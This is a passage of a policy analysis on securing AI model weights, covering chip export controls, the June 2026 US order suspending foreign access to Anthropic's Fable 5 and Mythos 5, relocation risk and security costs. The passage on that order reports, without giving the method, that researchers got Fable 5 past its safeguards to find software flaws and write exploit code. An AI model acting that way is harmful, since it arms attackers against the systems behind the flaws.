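A government might want to use a model as a large workforce, for example to search for software flaws or do AI research. Based on results from Umans, running 100,000 agents on separate tasks would take roughly 50,000 B300s, at 16 agents per server of eight chips. When Umans paired two servers, with one processing the input and the other generating the answers, the 16 chips handled 64 sessions. At that rate, 25,000 chips would be enough. Renting 25,000 to 50,000 B300s at $3 an hour each would cost between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion a year.

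The estimate is probably too high for a well-run system. Umans deliberately made its test hard by giving each request about 8,000 tokens of fresh input. Real agents mostly resend the same text at every step, and when Umans replayed agents' work on another setup, the system could reuse about 90% of the input. Faster agents would raise the estimate, however, because SemiAnalysis's measurements imply that an agent producing 200 tokens a second needs about 26 times as much hardware as one producing 30.

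Using older chips also raises the number needed. Sixteen B200s, the B300's predecessor, handled 16 sessions more slowly than eight B300s did, so 100,000 agents would need at least 100,000 B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* (2026) shows that K3 runs on H200s but lists no result at or above 30 tokens a second per user.

Chip limits therefore do little against a criminal group, which needs one or two servers and can rent them in many countries. They restrict a state more, but China could probably still run 100,000 agents, since smugglers alone seem to have brought it several hundred thousand advanced chips. To do so, it would have to take a large share of its best chips away from its AI companies. Running a million agents, or 100,000 while training its next model, would be much harder.

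### How each policy affects the other

Chip controls are meant to stop China from training models as strong as the best American ones. Someone who steals such a model doesn't need the chips to train it, so poor weight security can undo what the controls achieve. The theft also frees hardware for other work. If a training run would have occupied 50,000 B300s for three months, the thief could use them to run 100,000 to 200,000 agents instead.

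Chip controls can also make weight security more important, because a stolen model is more useful the further it is ahead of open ones. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, calls limits on chips and chipmaking equipment the "most efficient and direct" way to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the US. He reasons that the strongest models need enormous computing power and China can make only a limited number of chips.

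Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by an economic research firm, estimates how much computing power is at stake. It compares all the computing power installed in the US with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad:

| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rentals through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
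| Strict controls, with no H200 sales and little smuggling | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

A simple model connects these ratios to the lag. It uses effective computing power, the product of computing power and efficiency from Cotra's account. If the leaders' effective computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with *R* times less trails them by

12 × ln R / ln g months

If *g* is 10, a sixfold disadvantage gives a lag of about nine months. Distillation and other shortcuts reduce the effective disadvantage. If they cut it by a factor of three, from six to two, the lag falls to 3.6 months. Doubling the original disadvantage to twelve, with the same shortcuts, doubles the lag to 7.2 months. In the earlier example with no lasting harm, this would raise the value of a mandate from about $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion. The factors of ten and three are illustrative. Rhodium's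 ratios also cover whole countries, and most of a country's chips are not training its best model.

Supporters of strict controls also point to AI that builds its own successors. If American developers had to slow down for safety, Rhodium explains, they could realistically do so only if China slowed down too. Weight security would matter a great deal during such a pause, because one theft could give China the model that had worried the Americans enough to stop.

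The policies can also partly replace each other. A state with too few chips can do less with a stolen model, so preventing the theft is worth less. In the earlier formula, chip controls raise the lag *T* but lower the monthly harm *h*. If they lengthen the lag from four months to eight and *h* stays at $2 billion, the mandate's value rises from $0.9 billion to $2.1 billion. If the shortage also halves *h*, the value rises only to $1.05 billion. If it cuts *h* by more than 57%, the value falls below $0.9 billion. For criminals, *h* hardly changes because they need few chips. The claim that the policies reinforce each other is therefore strongest for attackers whom chip controls don't directly affect.

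Chip export controls may increase the risk of theft. A developer that can't get the chips to train a leading model has more to gain from stealing one, so a government that tightens chip controls has a reason to check its own companies' security at the same time.

### The rules in December 2026

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with several reversals. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, then let them resume three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 it began to allow sales of the more powerful H200 under licence. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, still cannot be sold to China.

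Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the licensed H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November, enough for 2,500 copies of Kimi K3 at two servers per copy. Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

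Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy, as long as the owner was not Chinese. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, says it wants to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule treats Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".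 The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exclusion for many American companies. It repeals the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some model weights but which the government never enforced.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. A data centre could therefore rent Chinese customers enough H200s for 47 copies of Kimi K3 before the new requirement applied. The rule is aimed at companies that train large models and run them for many users, and a small group with stolen weights would fall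 far below the threshold.

Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports another gap, an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) points out that American law also doesn't prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. Chris McGuire, an expert at the Council, expects Congress to pass further controls by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of the immersion lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips.

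### Chips that reach China anyway

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If the US could remove all of them, the American advantage would nearly double, which fits Rhodium's estimate that strict enforcement would double it in 2027.

Estimates of smuggling alone are uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarises data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

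Customs records give a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Grunewald describes another case, in which two people said a businesswoman had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. At that price of roughly $31,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion missing from Malaysia's records would correspond to about 100,000 chips. Shipments through Malaysia alone could therefore account for a substantial part of the total in Tavenner's article, though the records don't show what was in the servers.

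Even Nvidia has had trouble keeping track of its chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. On 3 December, senators asked Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire calls his answers evasive.

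Chinese companies are also replacing Nvidia's chips with their own. They held 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022 (Mills 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). These shares are weak evidence of how much China can produce, because a Chinese manufacturer's share grows whenever the US blocks an Nvidia sale, even if the manufacturer makes no more chips. Total output matters more, and Rhodium's projections for 2030 depend heavily on it.

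Opponents of tighter controls, including Huang, argue that the controls speed up this growth by forcing Chinese companies to buy local chips. The shift in market share fits that argument. But Beijing wants self-sufficiency with or without the controls, and Rhodium says it is deliberately giving up American chips to encourage Chinese production.

### Doubts about whether the controls still work

China's progress since 2022 looks like evidence against the controls. According to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), some experts thought the US was at least three years ahead when the controls began, but by July 2026 the lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. That figure may understate the usual lag, because Chow was writing only days after Kimi K3 came out, when the lag is at its smallest. AISI and CAISI found lags of several months for other models that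 summer, which is still far less than the gap in 2022.

More efficient models explain part of this. Kimi K3 reduces computation by using only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, and most of its layers use a fixed amount of memory however long the conversation gets. Such designs reduce the number of chips needed both to train a model and to run a stolen one. This weakens any control that assumes a particular task needs a fixed number of chips. Efficiency alone doesn't cancel the American advantage, though, because American developers can use the same designs on many more chips.

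Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that export controls can delay China but can no longer determine who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. This shows that Chinese models are popular but not that they are as capable as the best closed ones, since a company may choose a free model because it is good enough. The essay's concession that controls can delay China matters more here than its conclusion, because a delay can still make a weight-security mandate more valuable.

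A shortage of chips may encourage companies to publish their weights. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, and it released the weights a week later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, says that limited computing power makes open release more attractive, since other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Tighter controls could therefore make Chinese models weaker but also more likely to be open. A criminal waiting for a free substitute for a stolen model would then be more likely to get one, but it would be less capable.

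Still, the subscription freeze is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips for running models. It is weaker evidence of a shortage for training, because a company can reserve enough chips to train one excellent model and have too few left to serve its customers. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the November rule by training in China and running their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

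### Separating chips from other causes of the lag

The past lag can't show what chip controls achieve, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The controls have also been poorly enforced. If almost half of China's computing power comes from smuggled and rented chips, a small lag in 2026 shows little about what strict enforcement would do.

Amazon has far better access to chips than Moonshot, yet on release its open model Ergo trailed the best closed models by a much longer time than Moonshot's flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did. So chips alone are not enough to keep a developer close to the best models. But Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the comparison doesn't show that Moonshot would gain nothing from more chips.

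The November rule could be a better test. Rented capacity should start to disappear by the February 2027 deadline, and since training takes about three months, the effect should appear in new releases from the middle of that year. But the effects of the crackdown on distillation and of the funding problems Lambert predicted would appear around the same time, so a longer lag in late 2027 would fit all three explanations.

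Analysts could partly separate the effects of the rule from those of the crackdown on distillation by comparing Chinese companies with each other. Some rented a great deal of computing power abroad, while others relied on chips inside China. If the first group fell five months further behind and the second fell two, the rule would plausibly explain the extra three months. The crackdown affects both groups, so the comparison would remove much of its influence. The comparison would be imperfect because Chinese companies learn from each other's published models, so a slowdown at one would eventually slow the others.

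A more direct approach would compare Chinese and American models trained with the same amount of computing power. If the Chinese model performed as well, its developer's methods would be just as efficient, and a shortage of chips would be the most likely reason for any remaining lag at the frontier. If it did worse, better American methods or data would explain part of the lag. Distillation complicates the comparison because the student model's total leaves out the computing power that went into the teacher. Analysts would need to know how much each developer had distilled, as well as how many chips it had used and for how long.

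Few companies publish these numbers, and those that use smuggled chips have a strong reason not to. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings suggest that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the filings. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. That count would help with enforcement and show which companies lost chips in 2027 and how many. If several lost most of their rented capacity and their models still stayed only four to seven months behind, Amodei's claim that chips limit China's progress would be much harder to defend.

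## Whether security rules push AI development abroad

A shortage of chips also limits where American developers could go to avoid a law at home, though opponents of strict rules often warn that companies will leave. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that tighter Western regulation could help rivals in less regulated regions grow faster. That is weak evidence, since companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus. But a weight-security mandate that did drive a developer away could defeat its own purpose, because a thief could then steal the same weights in a country without the law.

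### What would have to move

A company can move its legal headquarters fairly quickly, but it gains little if the law covers every company that sells in the market. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the act, then still a draft. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice. To escape such a law, a developer has to give up its customers in the region as well as move its headquarters. A mandate that applied only to companies incorporated in one country would be much easier to avoid.

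Training runs are harder to move because they need chips, power and capital. The US and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). An American developer avoiding both countries would have to compete for the remaining tenth or build its own data centres. The European Commission hopes to triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years, but high energy prices and a lack of capital have held back construction so far. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, was reportedly negotiating in June at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about one-fortieth of Anthropic's valuation in a recent funding round.

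Regulation can still influence where companies build. *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused plans for a British data centre in 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty and high energy costs. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more, and nothing suggests that the regulation in question concerned weight security.

A mandate might even move some computing back to the developer's home country. RAND advises developers to keep their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. A company that did so might run its models from fewer foreign data centres. Customers abroad could still use the models, though some might get slower answers, and those that must process their data locally might have to use another provider.

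Staff can move abroad more easily than data centres. Strict security would make some researchers' work slower and more closely watched, and background checks would probably be hardest on foreign nationals. However, a researcher who left would usually have lower pay and access to fewer chips.

Customers can move fastest, sometimes by changing a setting so that their software sends requests to another company's model. A weight-security mandate gives them little reason to switch unless compliance costs raise prices noticeably.

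### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to two American models, which came close to testing how customers react. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report.

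On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could give any foreign person access to two of its models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

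Such letters tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has regularly sent them to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the code, does not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department regulate remote access. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadian programmers.

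Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). There appears to be no public ruling in the case.

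The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

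The government's motive is still unclear. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that officials wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were convenient. Others suspected a grudge against Anthropic. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models in February, after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But the government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), so the dispute with Anthropic is probably not the whole explanation. Customers have less reason to leave over a dispute with one company than over a lasting policy.

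### What the shutdown cost

Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported for the *Financial Times* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. By July the company's annualised revenue was $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. Revenue might have grown faster without the order, but a 38% rise in two months does not suggest that many customers had left.

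Spending data from American businesses also suggest that customers are staying with American developers. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, found that 34.4% of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic in April (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). By July the share was 43.5%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Ramp also found that businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American developers over open or Chinese models.

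Fable 5 sold less well than expected and accounted for only about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models. Analysts and investors mostly blamed its price and said political uncertainty had become secondary. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data-retention rules. Hammond attributes those rules to the Trump administration, but on 12 June Anthropic described its 30-day retention requirement as part of its own strategy against misuse. Safeguards can therefore put off customers even when no government restricts access.

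Ramp's figures cover only American businesses, but foreign customers had the most reason to leave. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80% of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude came from outside the United States in September 2025. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that foreign customers might drift towards models from their own countries, but nobody appears to have published figures showing whether they did.

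Foreign customers had few good alternatives. Birchall notes that Mistral's models still trail the best American ones. Birchall also cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of organisations put cost and performance ahead of keeping control in their own country. The survey was not about the shutdown, so it shows only why customers might have stayed.

Investors briefly expected a Chinese company to benefit. Shares in Zhipu, which makes Z.ai's GLM models, closed about 33% higher on 15 June, the first trading day after the order, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026). But JPMorgan and Bank of America had just become more optimistic about the company, and it was releasing GLM-5.2 around then, so the rise doesn't show how much effect the order had.

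Investors in Anthropic were calmer. On a crypto exchange, contracts that track the company's expected share price fell about 4% within minutes and then more than recovered, according to Oninvest. That market is a poor guide to what large investors think, but there was better evidence in August, when investors expected the company to be worth $2 trillion or more when it went public, about twice its valuation before the order. Anthropic did list the June controls as a risk in its prospectus and warned that similar action could harm its reputation with customers, employees and investors. Its warning of "material revenue losses" concerned the government's actions in February, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

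There is even less evidence on whether staff are moving abroad. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers at American companies would return to China, but no public count of departures seems to support or refute him. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's best models for two weeks, which is a weak reason to emigrate.

Governments may react more slowly and for longer. Politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Finland called for Europe to depend less on American AI, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that using such power unilaterally could push allies away over time. The Commission announced the EU's plan for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres and software nine days before the order, so the order did not cause it.

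### Guarding weights without restricting access

The June order restricted who could use the models, but a rule requiring developers to secure weights doesn't have to. A developer could meet RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) and still serve a customer in Toronto, because the customer receives only the model's answers.

The order also did not make the weights harder to steal. They stayed on the same servers while the service was off, so the chance of theft in the earlier formula did not change. The capability that worried the government was not unique to Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

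The burden on customers also differed from that of a weight-security mandate, which puts the work on the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether any foreign employee or contractor could reach the models, even indirectly through software that automatically switches to the newest model.

Security mandates and export controls are most alike in their effect on a developer's own staff. US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. If a government protected weights by adding them to the export-control list, foreign researchers might need a licence to handle them. A mandate that required citizenship or a security clearance would have a similar and lasting effect. Legislators can avoid most of this by limiting how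 many people can copy the weights and requiring individual checks on each of them, whatever their nationality.

### Encryption and satellites

Older American export controls lasted long enough for their effects to show. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one in eight days by trying possible values on otherwise idle computers. American companies such as Netscape sold software with strong encryption at home and a weaker version abroad.

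Foreign companies offered strong encryption despite US export controls. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The count shows that foreign buyers had alternatives to US products, but not how many they bought or whether the controls caused anyone to develop them.

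US export controls on encryption pushed some development abroad. In 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Australia and hired two local programmers to write strong encryption that it could sell worldwide. RSA itself stayed in the United States. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

In March 1999 Congress moved commercial communications satellites to the State Department's list of munitions, which made them harder to export. *The effects of export control on the space industry* (Zelnio, 2006) reports that American manufacturers' share of the market fell from an average of 83% before the change to about 50% afterwards. European manufacturers took advantage. Alcatel designed a satellite without restricted American parts, and China launched it in 2007.

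How much of that 33-point fall the controls caused is disputed. The telecommunications boom ended at about the same time, European manufacturers were improving anyway, and operators worldwide ordered only about twenty large satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift the shares a lot. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies blamed the controls for roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales. Those companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to guess high. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control in 2014.

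In both cases the controls restricted what foreigners could buy, as the June order did, and the clearest losses were foreign sales. Neither industry moved its headquarters abroad on any scale. These precedents are therefore a reason to worry about limits on access to American models, but they are little evidence of what a duty to guard weights would do. They also suggest that eighteen days were too few to show the effects of a lasting order.

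### Evidence from environmental rules

Environmental rules resemble a weight-security mandate more closely, because they raise the cost of production without restricting whom companies may sell to. Economists have studied for decades whether such rules push factories abroad. Simple comparisons can miss the effect, because governments may be more lenient with industries that already face strong foreign competition.

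Levinson and Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) corrected for this in data on US trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. For the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest, the extra costs explained an increase in net imports equal to more than half of the total growth in trade. So strict rules can move production, and studies that find no effect may have used the wrong method.

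*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviews the evidence and concludes that strict environmental rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects are small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as transport costs and closeness to customers.

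*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) explains part of the difference. Many of the dirtiest industries are the hardest to move, so they stay despite high costs, while industries that can move easily respond more strongly. AI development is a mixture of the two. Data centres are expensive and fixed to their power supply, but a finished model is a file that a company can copy to another country.

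### AI companies that have moved

The clearest cases of relocation are Chinese AI start-ups. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Chinese media reported that the company took about 40 of its roughly 120 employees in China and dismissed most of the others. HeyGen, which makes AI videos, had earlier moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles.

These companies did not move to escape a security mandate. Manus had taken money from the American investor Benchmark while the US government was restricting investment in Chinese AI, and a base in Singapore was likely to give it easier access to American capital, customers and technology. Manus still faced Chinese oversight after it moved. After Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls. Both companies also build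 their products largely on other developers' models, so they had no large training runs to move.

Larger Chinese developers have kept their headquarters at home and rented chips abroad, again because of a restriction on which chips they could buy. American companies are also expanding overseas, but that is different from relocating. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it would triple its international workforce to meet demand, and it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, while its best models were switched off.

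No leading American developer appears to have moved abroad because of a security rule. This is only modest reassurance, because existing rules are mild and nobody has yet seen how developers would react to a law requiring SL4.

### Which rules displace what

| Rule | What would most likely move | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to guard weights for every developer that sells in the country | Very little; perhaps some foreign hosting would come home | Moderate: chips and customers favour staying, but the strictest levels are untried |
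| The same duty only for developers based in the country | Legal headquarters, and possibly new data centres later | Weak: it rests mainly on the comparison with environmental rules |
| Limits on foreigners' access to models | Foreign customers, then perhaps foreign staff | Fairly strong for customers if the limits last; weak for staff |
| Limits on chip sales | Training runs, to countries where chips are for hire | Strong: Chinese developers have done this |

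Even a small risk of relocation can outweigh a mandate's benefit when the lag is short. Suppose a developer's departure would cost the country $10 billion and also wipe out the benefit *B*. If *q* is the chance that the mandate causes the departure, the mandate is worthwhile, leaving other costs aside, only if

(1 − q) × B > q × $10 billion

In the earlier example with no lasting harm, *B* was $0.9 billion for a four-month lag and $3.3 billion for a twelve-month lag. The country could therefore accept a risk of about 8% in the first case and 25% in the second. The $10 billion figure is illustrative. Losing a company like Anthropic could cost far more, which would lower both limits.

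A security law that applies to any developer selling to customers in the country, wherever the developer is based, makes moving abroad less attractive. It also preserves much of the benefit if a developer leaves anyway, because the developer must still comply for as long as it sells there. Enforcement would be harder, since inspectors can't simply enter a data centre abroad, but the government could still fine the developer or bar it from the market.

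## Security costs and the advantage of large developers

A developer that stays and complies has to pay for its security, and the bill weighs most heavily on small companies because much of it is fixed. A security team that works day and night, or software that keeps staff from copying the weights, costs about as much for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a million. If the fixed costs are *F* a year, revenue is *R*, and other security costs take a share *v* of revenue, security takes up

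F / R + v

of everything the company earns. Suppose *F* is $50 million. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half of it on the fixed costs. Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, would spend 0.08%.

The real difference is probably smaller than 650-fold, because some costs grow with the company. A developer with twenty data centres has to guard all of them and vet far more people. A start-up may also find some strict measures easier. Several of RAND's experts wanted developers to give no more than a few dozen people access to the weights. That would be a big change for OpenAI but perhaps no change for a company with forty employees. Still, these effects would have to be enormous to cancel the difference.

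### What high security requires

The measures become more disruptive towards the top of RAND's scale. At SL3, a developer searches its premises for intruders and hidden devices and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems. At SL4, it also needs special hardware for every outside connection to the weights, periodically tests its employees' integrity, and vets its investors. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity much more than lower levels do.

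Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a developer trains its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in even more isolated areas, and any code must pass tests and carry a digital signature before it runs there. Staff vetting has five tiers, and the most trusted staff face interviews, close monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes such rooms as having thick concrete walls and armed guards.

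Slower research could cost developers more than the walls and guards. Under the draft, large files can move between isolated areas only on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. That would hurt the largest developers most. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs". She also said US security clearances take too long for the industry, which employs many foreigners.

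Large developers have advantages besides money. Chips need years of design work before they can meet the draft's requirements, so developers have to influence chipmakers early. Nvidia has much more reason to listen to a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips than to a start-up. Thiergart and colleagues name contributors who include the security chief of OpenAI and several Anthropic employees, but no one from a small company that trains large models. The list was unfinished, and the leading companies know the most about the problem, but a standard that suits their networks and budgets may not suit those of other developers.

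### What it costs

Nobody appears to have published a price for SL3 or SL4. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo estimates that full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Nevo helped write the RAND study that introduced the scale, so the estimate deserves some weight. But it covers whole data centres, much of whose capacity developers would build anyway, and the essay doesn't give the extra cost of security separately.

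RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 sites for running finished models are possible with existing technology, a more optimistic view than RAND held in 2024. Such a site would have fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who could enter, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response. A company that updates its models every few weeks for millions of customers would find it very restrictive.

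Developers also have to work out many of the security details themselves. Existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Monitoring tools made for ordinary offices may also fail at the data-transfer speeds of AI data centres. A common standard would let small companies reuse a design instead of paying for their own.

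The best available figures for SL3 come from the Pentagon. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, makes defence contractors prove that they protect sensitive but unclassified information. RAND's SL3 includes the security standard behind CMMC Level 2 and, as a future step, the measures in Level 3. The Pentagon published its cost estimates with the final rule in the Federal Register (2024):

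| Cost | Small company | Larger company | Small company's cost as a share of the larger one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 certification, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 | 89% |
| Level 3 measures, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million | 13% |
| Level 3 measures, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million | 12% |

The cost of certification is almost entirely fixed, but the Level 3 measures cost small companies much less because their systems tend to be simpler. Even so, a contractor with annual revenue of $10 million would spend 27% of it on the one-off measures, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.2%.

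The Pentagon estimated that the Level 3 measures would cost a small company about $4.2 million over three years and a larger one $33.5 million. AI developers should expect to pay more for SL3. The estimates leave out the cost of the Level 2 measures, which contractors were already required to have, and CMMC was not designed for files that thousands of chips use at once. The Pentagon also relied on its own experts' judgement rather than companies' actual costs, and contractors had complained that its earlier estimates were too low.

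These sums are modest next to the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. A company that can pay for that training can probably afford SL3. The fixed cost of security becomes a serious barrier for a developer near the frontier only if the law requires SL4 or SL5, and there is no usable estimate of what those levels cost.

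### Evidence from privacy and accounting rules

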